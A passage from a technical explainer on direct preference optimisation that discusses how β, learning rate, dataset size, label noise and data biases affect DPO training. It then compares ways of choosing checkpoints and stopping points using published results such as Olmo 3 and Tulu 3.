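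*Tulu 3* (2024) compared ordinary DPO, the length-normalised version and SimPO, a related loss without a reference model. Only the length-normalised version improved on the starting checkpoint overall. This result supports using that loss in that recipe, but it is weak evidence about the effect of setting β to 5, because the loss and the scale of β changed together. Developers still have to tune each version separately. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, reports sweeps over learning rate, β and batch size for both ordinary and length-normalised DPO.

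β has yet another scale in IPO and SLiC, where it fixes a target gap. Even the two ways of writing the IPO loss differ by a factor of two, so "β = 0.1" has no definite meaning until the loss is known.

### How the learning rate and run length change the effect

β determines the best gap for a pair, but a run may stop long before reaching it. The single-pair model from the discussion of growing margins shows how much this matters. Under plain gradient descent, the margin $m$ satisfies $m+e^m=1+kt$, where $k$ is proportional to the learning rate and to β². Dividing $m$ by β gives the log-ratio gap. The table compares gaps for the same pair after different amounts of training, with the sum of the learning rates over all steps in relative units.

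| Sum of learning rates | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 44 | 46 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 457 | 92 | 25 |

A higher β moves the model further in the shortest run but less far in the longest, because β also multiplies the gradient. At the start, when every margin is zero, the gradient on each pair's gap has size β/2, so with a low β the gap changes slowly at first but keeps changing for longer.

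Kruzhilov found the same effect in a language model. He trained a 4B Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from NVIDIA, using adapters and plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The first gradients were proportional to β to within about 2%. At the lowest β, 0.0005, the model barely changed. The final KL divergence was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 but 0.54 at β = 0.01.

He explains this by assuming that a pair stops moving once the push on it, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta H)$, falls below some tolerance $\tau$. The gap at that point is

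$$H=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big)$$

Below $\beta=2\tau$, the push is too weak from the start to move the model. The gap is largest near $\beta=4.6\,\tau$ and shrinks beyond that. The formula matches the shape of his results, but he estimated $\tau$ from the same runs, so it would predict new results less accurately.

Most developers use optimisers such as AdamW or RMSProp, which rescale the gradients and so hide much of this effect. Kruzhilov still saw it with AdamW at very small β. In the usual range, the model normally moves more when β is lower, as it did in the Reddit sweep, which used RMSProp.

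The schedule and the batch size matter in a similar way. A schedule that lowers the learning rate towards zero reduces the sum of the learning rates, and larger batches mean fewer updates for the same pairs. *SmolTulu* used a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ with 12 pairs per batch for one of its models. The ratio of learning rate to batch size was about 17 times that of Tülu 3's 8B model, so the learning rates add up to about 17 times as much over the same number of pairs. A reader who knew only β could infer little about how far either model had moved.

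The widest recent test, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026), varied both the learning rate and β. The researchers trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on open preference data from the Olmo team. For each model, they tried all nine combinations of three learning rates, from 1 to 4 × 10⁻⁶, and three values of β, from 0.01 to 0.04, and extended this grid where necessary. Language models judged the chat responses.

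For the 4B model, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. With a gap of that size, the better model wins 84.5% of comparisons. The best setting scored 176 points above the SFT model and the worst about 119 points below it, so DPO with poorly chosen settings can make a model worse.

At that size, the best settings for chat and for a group of fixed tests, such as science and mathematics questions, both used a β of 0.01, but the learning rate was five times higher for the fixed tests (2 × 10⁻⁶) than for chat (4 × 10⁻⁷). Tuning β at a single learning rate would have missed one of these settings. The shared grid stops at a β of 0.04, so these results don't show how the more common value of 0.1 would have done.

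The best learning rate also depends on model size. Mahadik and colleagues estimate that the best rate for chat rises from the 0.6B to the 1.7B model, then falls as models grow to 14B. *Tulu 3* used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for its 8B model and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for its 70B model. In the Reddit results, all three sizes had the same learning rate. If larger models generally need lower rates, this would have put the 6.9B model at a disadvantage, yet it was still more resistant than the 1B model. The learning rate alone therefore probably doesn't explain the difference between sizes.

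Validation loss is a poor guide to choosing β. The DPO loss depends on β times the gap, so a gap of 100 at β = 0.01 gives the same loss as a gap of 50 at β = 0.02. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov compared two runs with these values of β, using twice the learning rate for the run at β = 0.01. Their validation losses were almost identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points.

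Mahadik and colleagues found that choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave chat scores that were, on average, 62% of the way from the best setting's score to the worst's. For the 0.6B model, this method picked the worst setting. Differences in β do not fully explain this, since even among runs with the same β, the rank correlation between lower loss and better overall scores ranged from −0.67 to 0.67.

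### Changing β during training

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue in *β-DPO* that the best β depends on how different the two responses in a pair are, so one fixed value doesn't suit every pair. They trained Pythia 1.4B for one epoch on HH, where both responses are often reasonable, and found that raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected responses with weaker ones written by an SFT model, a higher β helped. They think that pairs whose responses are easy to tell apart contain little useful information, and that a model trained on them at a low β therefore overfits.

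Their method, β-DPO, sets a new β for each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\beta_0\,\big[1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)\big]$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the starting value, usually 0.1, $\bar M$ is the average margin in the batch, $M_0$ is a running average of earlier margins, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly β adjusts. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a batch whose average margin is 0.4 above the running average, β rises from 0.1 to 0.12. Because $M_0$ rises with the margins, β should stay near its starting value rather than increase steadily during the run. The method also leaves out a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs with unusually large or small margins.

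On HH, β-DPO raised the win rate from 26.2% to 30.2% for Pythia 410M, from 42.8% to 48.7% for the 1.4B model and from 51.5% to 57.1% for the 2.8B model. Part of this gain comes from the filter. Filtering alone helped the smallest model more than changing β alone did (29.0% against 27.2%), but it helped the largest model less (53.4% against 55.2%). On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 40.4% to 43.4%.

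A later comparison by other researchers supports this. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a 1B Llama model trained with β-DPO beat the same model trained with ordinary DPO in 57.6% of comparisons, with responses only 1.6% longer. The test had 224 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so the advantage could be small.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, a method that adjusts β for each pair separately. It estimates how the current model would behave if it had been trained with a slightly lower or higher β. This requires no further training, because the method simulates the change by moving the model's token scores a little away from the reference model's scores or towards them. The method lowers β for a pair if a lower β would separate the chosen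 response from the rejected one more clearly and a higher β would separate them less clearly. It raises β in the opposite case and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step, so β can drift over a run.

Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback, had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 46.4% with ε-DPO and 40.3% with DPO. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 35.6% and 26.8%. The MT-Bench scores hardly differed. Lee and colleagues took the DPO results from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. In a separate experiment with Gemma 2 2B on HH, they trained models with both methods themselves, at four values of β, and the best ε-DPO model beat the best DPO model. This is stronger evidence that adjusting β improves on a good fixed value.

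β-DPO raises β when margins are large, while ε-DPO tends to raise it for pairs with small margins, which the model finds hard to rank. Lee and colleagues point out that a higher β strengthens the gradient, so they raise it to make the model learn more from confusing pairs, whereas Wu and colleagues raise it to make updates more conservative. The two groups also disagree about adjusting β for each pair. When 40% of the training pairs had the weaker rejected responses, adjusting β for each pair in β-DPO reduced the win rate from 29.2% to 16.8%, while adjusting it for each batch raised the win rate to 34.9%.

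Both papers may be right about their own rule, since a higher β has both effects, but their results don't establish which pairs should get a higher β. The results are also weak evidence about long training. Wu and colleagues compared values of β after a single epoch. Lee and colleagues tracked Llama through training, with a checkpoint every fifth of an epoch, and found that larger adjustments to β made both the KL divergence and the win rate rise faster. Neither experiment shows whether adapting β would postpone a later decline.

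## Does more preference data delay the decline?

More preference data can delay overfitting caused by training repeatedly on the same pairs, but not a decline that begins before any pair repeats. In the best-documented recent case, models trained on more new pairs eventually did worse on some tasks. The choice of pairs to add matters at least as much as the number.

### Pairs, passes and steps

"More training" can mean more distinct pairs, more passes over them or more optimiser steps, and changing one usually changes another. With $N$ distinct pairs, $E$ epochs and $B$ pairs per step, the number of steps is

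$$S=\frac{N\times E}{B}$$

The table shows three runs with 128 pairs per step.

| Distinct pairs | Epochs | Pairs processed, counting repeats | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1 | 60,000 | 469 |
| 60,000 | 3 | 180,000 | 1,406 |
| 180,000 | 1 | 180,000 | 1,406 |

The two longer runs take the same number of steps, but one trains on 60,000 pairs three times and the other trains on 180,000 pairs once. If they also share a learning-rate schedule, any systematic difference between the resulting models must come from the data. Comparing the 469-step run with either of them is less informative, because the longer run also trains for three times as many steps.

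During the first epoch every batch is new, so the loss that the software records for a batch before updating the model is effectively a held-out loss. If it falls throughout the epoch while the model's responses get worse, repetition can't be the cause. (The model can still pick up quirks from a pair it sees only once.)

More pairs of the same kind would not delay the decline in a model that peaks partway through its first epoch. Suppose a model peaks after 23,000 of the 92,000 Reddit pairs, a quarter of the way through. With four times as many pairs and the same learning rate in the early steps, the first 23,000 pairs would have the same effect, so the model would peak at the same step, now a sixteenth of the way through the epoch.

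Even the first epoch sometimes includes text the model has already trained on. A dataset may contain several pairs for the same prompt, and the SFT stage may have used the same dataset, as it did in the Reddit experiments.

### Where Olmo 3 peaked

The most detailed recent results on dataset size come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI on a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through one epoch of DPO with the length-normalised loss, a β of 5 and 128 pairs per step. For most pairs, the chosen response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B.

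The team trained an Instruct model on different numbers of these Qwen pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Beyond that, more data lowered the scores or made no difference. Scores on AIME 2024, a test of competition mathematics problems, were still rising with more data when the other two began to drop.

At 128 pairs per step, the peak for AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic corresponds to roughly 590 to 780 steps. ZebraLogic puzzles have correct answers, so a judge's preference for long answers can't explain the peak there, as it might for the Reddit summaries and HH dialogues.

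With one epoch and a fixed batch size, doubling the number of pairs also doubles the number of steps, so these curves don't show that a larger dataset is worse in itself. Ettinger and colleagues treat dataset size as a way to control the total amount of optimisation. They tuned it together with the learning rate and call early stopping important for good results in preference tuning.

The final datasets contained 200,000 pairs for Think and 259,922 for Instruct, although the 7B Think model used only 150,000.

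| Model | Pairs | Approximate steps | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 150,000 | 1,170 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 32B Think | 200,000 | 1,560 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 7B Instruct | 260,000 | 2,030 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

All three runs went well past the point where AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores had peaked. This may still be consistent with the curves, which came from Qwen pairs alone, whereas the final Instruct data also included GPT-judged pairs and multi-turn conversations. The team also wanted the best result across many benchmarks, and scores on some of them, such as AIME, improve with longer training.

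The three runs also used different learning rates. Their schedules were of the same type, so the sum of the learning rates over all steps is proportional to the peak rate times the number of steps. This sum was about 22 times as large for the 7B Instruct model as for the 7B Think model, although the Instruct dataset was less than twice as large. A performance peak at 100,000 pairs in one recipe therefore does not reliably indicate the best dataset size for another.

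The best dataset size also depends on the task. After DPO, the 7B Think model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 77.9 to 75.9, and the 32B Think model's score fell from 83.7 to 82.3. A smaller dataset might have avoided these losses, but the content of the preference pairs, rather than their number, could also have caused them.

Separating the effect of more preference pairs from that of more training steps would require comparing runs with the same number of steps. For example, a developer could train three models for 1,000 steps each, with 128 pairs per step. The first would see 128,000 distinct pairs once, the second 32,000 pairs four times, and the third 8,000 pairs sixteen times. If the responses began to get worse at the same step in all three runs, repetition would not be the cause.

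A search of preprints posted since June 2025 turned up no DPO study that varies the number of preference pairs while keeping the number of training steps fixed. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) fixes training at 1,000 steps of 128 pairs, but it varies which models write the responses, not the number of pairs. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports diminishing returns from training Llama 3.1 8B on increasingly large sets of pairs, but each run lasted one epoch, so the larger sets also meant more steps.

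### More responses to the same prompts

An easy way to enlarge a preference dataset is to sample more responses to its existing prompts. Ant Group's Ling team reports trying this in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a technical report on two large models. The team generated the additional responses at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Performance declined slightly compared with the original dataset, and the team now recommends diverse, unique prompts instead.

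The report gives no figures for this experiment and doesn't say whether the model trained for more steps on the larger dataset. If it did, the longer training could explain the decline, even if the repeated prompts did no harm.

A much smaller experiment suggests the same thing. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a model to write sonnets and scored them with chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters a text shares with a reference text. With one pair for each of 65 prompts, DPO raised the score from 41.46 to a best of 41.74 after four epochs. With 325 pairs for 65 prompts, DPO never improved on the SFT model.

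The amount of training doesn't easily explain this difference, since four epochs on 65 pairs use 260 pairs, counting repeats, and one epoch on the larger set uses 325. But a gain of 0.28 points is tiny and could be due to chance, so the experiment shows at most that having five times as many pairs doesn't always help.

### Why a smaller dataset can do better

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five open preference datasets by training eight SFT models on each with the same settings and averaging the scores over 14 benchmarks. TuluDPO, by far the largest of the five, gave the best average for all eight models, so smaller datasets had no general advantage.

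They then built a smaller dataset, UltraMix, from all five. They removed duplicates and kept pairs in which the prompt was well written and a separate reward model also scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one. The first version underperformed on code and instruction following, so they added 17,000 pairs on maths and code, then 3,000 more on information seeking and reasoning.

| Training data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
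|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | About 270,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix with more maths and code | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, final version | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final version has 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO but did better on all eight models. With the same batch size and number of epochs, training also took 30% fewer steps, which could explain part of the gain. Shorter training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the average rose for every model when a later version went from 170,000 to 190,000 pairs, which lengthened training by about 12%. The better choice of pairs is the more plausible cause.

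*Olmo 3* contains another example of how much the choice of pairs matters. In one experiment, Ettinger and colleagues kept the total at 100,000 pairs but took half of them from a single subject. When that subject was code, scores on code benchmarks fell. A code prompt does not help if the two responses differ in something other than the quality of the code.

The quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses also matters. When the team used stronger models to write new preference data, the average score over nine benchmarks was 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the older data. The researchers suspected that both responses in a pair were now too good to differ much. Including weaker models raised the average to 56.3, and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised it to 57.4.

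*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that the quality of the rejected one may have little effect. The finding that weaker rejected responses help could also be right if they help mainly when the two responses would otherwise be almost equally good.

Pairs with nearly equal responses are common. Pang and colleagues report that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback have a rating gap of less than one point. DPO on the closest pairs gave the lowest win rates, so a developer could double a dataset by adding such pairs and gain little. However, results improved when Pang and colleagues ran DPO on the clearer pairs first and then SFT on only the chosen responses from the 7,387 closest pairs.

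### What wrong labels do to the margin

Adding data also adds wrong labels. Suppose that judges prefer the first of two responses 80% of the time, but 10% of the recorded verdicts are reversed. The first response then wins in $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$ of the records. With many verdicts per pair, the best margin falls from 1.39 to $\ln(0.74/0.26)=1.05$. The same happens with one verdict per pair if the model treats many pairs as alike. On fresh data, random errors therefore make the model less confident than it should be.

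Wrong labels do more damage when pairs repeat. If the model correctly prefers one kind of response with a margin of 2.2, the factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ in the gradient is 0.1 for a pair with the right label and 0.9 for a pair with the wrong label, so the mislabeled pair gets nine times the weight. As long as the model treats the pairs as alike, nine right labels balance one wrong one. Once the model has trained on the pairs often enough to tell them apart, it can learn the wrong label for the mislabeled pair.

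A simple remedy is conservative DPO, a name that *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) credits to Mitchell. It applies label smoothing, an older technique for training classifiers on noisy labels. With $m$ for the margin and $\varepsilon$ for the assumed share of wrong labels, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $\sigma(m)-(1-\varepsilon)$, which is zero at $m=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the loss for a pair with one label is lowest at a margin of 2.20, or a log-ratio gap of 22 at β = 0.1. If the margin grows beyond that, gradient descent reduces it.

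The finite target results partly from how the loss is derived. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) starts from the probability of the recorded label when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are wrong, $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\sigma(-m)$. Maximising the logarithm of this probability would still push the margin $m$ to infinity. The derivation instead replaces the logarithm of the average with the average of the logarithms, which is never larger, and this change creates the finite optimum.

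Robust DPO, the method proposed in *Provably Robust DPO*, aims to undo the effect of the wrong labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This loss subtracts the term for the opposite label, whereas the smoothed loss adds it. Averaged over random errors at rate $\varepsilon$, this loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct labels. The next table gives the best margins for the example, with $\varepsilon$ set to the true error rate of 10%. Without errors, the best margin would be 1.39.

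| Loss | Many verdicts | One verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.05 | Infinite |
| Conservative DPO | 0.81 | 2.20 |
| Robust DPO | 1.39 | Infinite |

Only robust DPO recovers the right margin when a pair has many verdicts. Conservative DPO ends up further from that margin than ordinary DPO, because it smooths labels that the errors have already made less certain. However, conservative DPO is the only one of the three with a finite target when a pair has just one verdict.

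Robust DPO could make repeated passes more harmful. At a margin of 5, ordinary DPO's push to widen the margin has shrunk to 0.007, while robust DPO's is still 0.13. As the margin grows further, robust DPO's push approaches $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)=0.125$ rather than zero. A developer who expects to train for several epochs on pairs with one label each therefore has more reason to choose conservative DPO over robust DPO.

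Experiments suggest that conservative and robust DPO help only to a degree. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped between 0 and 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. Both methods slowed the loss of performance, but results still dropped noticeably at the higher flip rates. The paper proposes a rival method, which performed best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Both methods assume the same error rate for every pair, which is likely a weakness because errors are probably more common when two responses are almost equally good. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a separate rate for each pair. A pair with an estimated rate of 50% has no influence on training, and above 50% the loss can favour the opposite label. This makes sense if the estimates are accurate, but an inaccurate one could make the model learn the reverse of a correct label.

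The real error rate is hard to know. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that most human annotation has an error rate of 5% to 20%. Djuhera and colleagues found that a reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70–80% of pairs in four of their five datasets. But the reward model makes mistakes too, and some pairs have no clear winner, so the other 20–30% of labels aren't necessarily all wrong.

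New preference pairs don't necessarily prevent a decline when labels are noisy. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, trained a 3B Llama model for three rounds, with new responses after each round and 10% of the labels flipped. Performance peaked in the second round and dropped in the third. They attribute the drop to accumulated noise, but each round also used the previous round's model as its reference, which could have contributed.

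### Faults that the pairs teach

Random errors partly cancel out as a dataset grows, but systematic errors do not. Suppose the longer response is chosen in 70% of pairs. If nothing else distinguishes the responses, the loss is lowest when the margin in favour of the longer one is $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. Doubling the number of pairs does not change this target, and it helps the model learn it more accurately.

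Learning a bias in the preference data is a different problem from training for too long, although the results can look the same. If the data favors long answers, a model that learns to write them is learning a real pattern in the preferences. Held-out pairs from the same source have the same bias, so the held-out loss improves as the model learns it. Stopping early limits how much of the bias the model learns, but it also limits what else the model learns from the pairs.

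Ettinger and colleagues found a strong length bias in their unfiltered data. In a fifth of the pairs that GPT had judged, the chosen response was more than 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. For the Qwen pairs, the figure was 564 tokens. The team limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs, which made the model's responses much shorter. Scores on mathematics tests fell, but in informal trials the team almost always preferred the shorter answers. The model trained on the filtered pairs also did better after the later reinforcement-learning stage.

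A preference for length is a fault only on some tasks. When the Ling team added a length penalty to the DPO loss, answers got shorter but overall performance did not improve. Ordinary DPO did better, particularly on maths and code, where the team thinks hard problems need long solutions. This is a reason to filter chat data separately, as Ettinger and colleagues did, instead of discouraging length on every task.

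Even a small bias in the data can have a large effect. This may have happened on HH, where the model's replies almost doubled in length. A developer could test how much of such a change comes from the data by training for the same number of steps on pairs with matched lengths. If the replies stayed short, the original pairs would be the cause; otherwise, something else in the training would be.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* gives an example unrelated to length, in which one training set rewards a model for keeping its answer when a user argues against it. As this set grew, the model soon stopped getting better at resisting misleading arguments, but it accepted fewer valid corrections. A developer could stop adding pairs once resistance stops improving, but teaching the model when to change its mind would require pairs in which the preferred response accepts a correction.

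## How should one decide when to stop?

The most dependable way to choose a stopping point is to save checkpoints throughout the run, have each one answer held-out prompts, and compare the answers. The figures that DPO software records during training take almost no extra compute, but in several studies they did not identify the best model. Researchers also disagree on whether early stopping is usable, though much of the disagreement stems from which measure is used to decide when to stop.

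### Loss and accuracy

The training loss is the least useful guide, since it keeps falling even as the responses get worse. In the Reddit experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between a DPO checkpoint's win rate and either its loss or its ranking accuracy. Differences in β could have hidden a relation with the loss, but they matter less for accuracy, which ignores the size of the margins. IPO showed a weak positive relation between accuracy and win rate, but only because larger models ranked more pairs correctly and also wrote better summaries. There was no visible relation among models of the same size, which is the comparison that matters for deciding when to stop.

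Accuracy on the training pairs can track benchmark performance in small models but not in larger ones. Mahadik and colleagues compared this accuracy with the average score on eleven benchmarks, among runs that shared a value of β. The rank correlation was 0.95 for the 0.6B model and 1.00 for the 1.7B model, but −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11 for the 4B, 8B and 14B models. Each comparison involved only a few learning rates, so these numbers are imprecise. Still, a developer who had tested the metric on the two small models would have had good reason to trust it, and would then have chosen badly if they relied on it for the 8B model.

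Held-out loss is the usual criterion for early stopping in machine learning, but the evidence against it in DPO is more direct. Barla and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback with adapters and a β of 0.1. After each epoch, they had the model answer the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, and Llama 3 70B judged the answers against those of the model before DPO. For every base model, the win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped considerably. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the best win rate, and higher losses were associated with better win rates. Stopping at the lowest loss would therefore probably have ended training too soon. This could happen if the model became more confident on a few pairs it misranked, which would raise the average loss even while its responses were still improving.

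A worse model can have a lower loss, even without any sampling error. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves this with two models that choose among three responses, where A is the best and C is the worst.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.59 | 69% |
| Model 2 | 56% | 43% | 1% | 0.64 | 70% |

Model 1 has the lower loss, but it wins slightly less often and has moved further from the initial model. It separates A from B much more sharply, which lowers the loss, but it gives a third of its probability to C. The win rates differ by only one point, so the example shows that loss and win rate can disagree, but not that they usually disagree by much.

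Rafailov and colleagues contrast DPO with pretraining and instruction tuning, where earlier work found that a lower loss goes with better performance. But the loss can mislead even in instruction tuning. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) describes an SFT run in which the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, from epoch 2, had a length-controlled win rate of 16.5% on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers instead chose the checkpoint whose answers to 100 held-out prompts did best against GPT-4 Turbo's. That checkpoint, from epoch 11, scored 29.77%. Because the run used SFT, it doesn't show where a DPO run peaks, but it suggests that even a small test of generated answers can be a better way to choose a checkpoint than the loss.

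### Chosen log-probability, KL divergence and length

The log-probability of the chosen responses, the KL divergence and the length of the model's answers measure how the model has changed but not whether it has improved, so they work better as warnings than as rules for choosing a checkpoint.

Stopping as soon as chosen responses start to lose probability would be too early, because win rates in the Reddit runs dropped only after a larger fall. How far the probability can fall before win rates drop depends on the setup, and nobody has published a threshold that carries over to new models. A developer who has already trained the same model on similar data can check how far it had fallen when win rates began to drop in that run. Without an earlier run for comparison, it is hard to tell from the probability of chosen responses when to stop.

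Estimating the KL divergence requires responses from the current model but no judge. However, KL divergence alone does not determine quality. On HH, the model trained with a length penalty had a much lower KL divergence than the ordinary one and still had a higher win rate. A sudden jump in KL divergence between two checkpoints is a good reason to examine the model's answers at those checkpoints, but a smooth rise gives the developer little information.

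Response length is the easiest of the three to track once the samples exist. A jump like the one on HH is a reason to look more closely, but a fixed limit on growth would stop some useful runs, because hard maths problems can need longer solutions. Ettinger and colleagues weighed length against quality. They trained Olmo 3 Instruct on datasets with different limits on the length gap between chosen and rejected responses and took the best checkpoint for each limit. They then chose among these checkpoints by comparing scores with length and by reading answers to informal test questions they call "vibe tests".

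It also helps to record how many answers reach the maximum length or repeat themselves. These faults can appear before an average score moves much, and a program can count them without a judge.

### The dispute over early stopping

Barla and colleagues write that "early-stopping is not an option" for DPO, because developers cannot monitor the win rate during training and the held-out loss is a poor substitute for it. Ettinger and colleagues, by contrast, call early stopping important for good results in preference tuning.

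Barla and colleagues give convincing evidence about stopping on held-out loss. Ettinger and colleagues instead trained candidates with different learning rates and numbers of pairs, scored the finished models on an evaluation suite, and read sample answers before making the final choice. Both groups could be right, since a run can go on too long even if one cannot tell from its held-out loss when to stop it.

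A developer can monitor the win rate during DPO training by saving checkpoints and generating text from them separately, even though the training loop does not generate text. Barla and colleagues did this after every epoch to draw their win-rate curves. When they compared their method, PEPO, with two others, they also reported each method at its best epoch, which amounts to choosing a checkpoint by win rate.

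In the Olmo 3 experiments, as in *Zephyr*, each candidate was a complete run with its own learning-rate schedule, not a checkpoint from a longer run. The results are therefore more direct evidence for planning a shorter run than for stopping a long one early. A developer can use a long run to find the approximate peak, then train again with a schedule that ends there, but this takes more compute.

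Ending a run and choosing a checkpoint are also separate decisions. *Don't stop me now* (2026) compared validation criteria on classification tasks, not DPO. The ranking of the criteria changed substantially under patience-based stopping, which ends a run after a set number of checks without improvement, compared with choosing a checkpoint after training. The same could happen in DPO, where the scores are noisy and a skill may improve again after a temporary drop. If the planned run is short, it is safer to let it finish and choose a checkpoint afterwards. Ending it early makes sense when the answers have plainly broken down or the remaining training is expensive.

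One remaining objection to early stopping is that different skills can peak at different times, in which case any single checkpoint is a compromise, however well the developer measures it. Olmo 3's scores on competition mathematics, for example, kept rising after its chat scores had started to fall.

### What does it cost to judge the answers?

Barla and colleagues report that one epoch of ordinary DPO on Llama 3 8B took 3.61 hours. Generating and judging the 805 answers took about 30 minutes on an NVIDIA GH200 or 1.25 hours on an older A100. One evaluation per epoch would therefore add about 14% to 35% to the training time, but this comparison is rough because they don't specify which GPU the training time refers to. The evaluation times are also for PEPO, which combines several adapters at every token, so evaluating an ordinary DPO model would take less time.

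Evaluating ten checkpoints from one epoch at 30 minutes each would take five hours, longer than the training itself. It would be faster to test all ten on 200 prompts and only the best three on the full set. If evaluation time is proportional to the number of prompts, the first round takes about 75 minutes and the second 90, for a total of just over half the original time.

Larger evaluation suites take more compute, but evaluation's share of total compute falls as models grow. Mahadik and colleagues spent 29% of their 11,849 GPU-hours on evaluation, using eleven benchmarks and two judges on a checkpoint about every tenth of a run. For the 0.6B model trained on the Olmo data, evaluation took 410 GPU-hours and training took 234, so evaluation was 64% of the total. For the 14B model, evaluation took 614 GPU-hours and training took 2,809, which reduced evaluation's share to 18%. Ettinger and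 colleagues put evaluation at 10% to 20% of their compute budget while developing the recipe on the 7B model.

A developer comparing settings can save some of this money by using early scores to drop the worst ones. Mahadik and colleagues ranked their settings by average score after 600 steps, about 30% of the run, and compared that ranking with the final one. The rank correlations were 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. Dropping the worst settings at that point would usually have been safe. Dropping them earlier is riskier. On UltraFeedback, the correlation for the 1.7B model's chat scores was only 0.08 at step 96, but rose to 0.72 at step 144.

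These correlations do not show when to stop, though. If every setting lost five points between step 600 and the end, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect, even though every run had gone on too long. A developer has to compare a run with its own earlier checkpoints to find its peak.

### Why one score is not enough

The Olmo 3 7B Think model improved on most benchmarks after DPO, but not all. The table shows some of the largest changes in both directions. Each score is the average of three evaluation runs.

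| Benchmark | What it tests | After SFT | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 67.8 | 75.1 | +7.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Chat | 43.9 | 50.6 | +6.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 57.6 | 62.7 | +5.1 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 30.0 | 28.3 | −1.7 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 77.9 | 75.9 | −2.0 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 94.4 | 92.4 | −2.0 |

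DPO raised the AIME score substantially but lowered the IFEval score, so a developer who checked only one of them could choose a different model depending on which it was. The 17 scores that Ettinger and colleagues report rose by 2.2 points on average, even though six of them fell. Scores can diverge even within a subject, as MATH fell while AIME, which also tests mathematics, rose.

The drops on IFEval and MATH are probably more than noise. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated 14 models three times each and found that repeated scores varied with a standard deviation of about 0.88 points on IFEval and 0.25 on MATH. For the difference between two averages of three runs, the standard errors are about 0.7 and 0.2 points, so a drop of 2.0 is well outside the usual variation on both. (This covers only the randomness of evaluation. A second training run with a different random seed might give a different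 result.)

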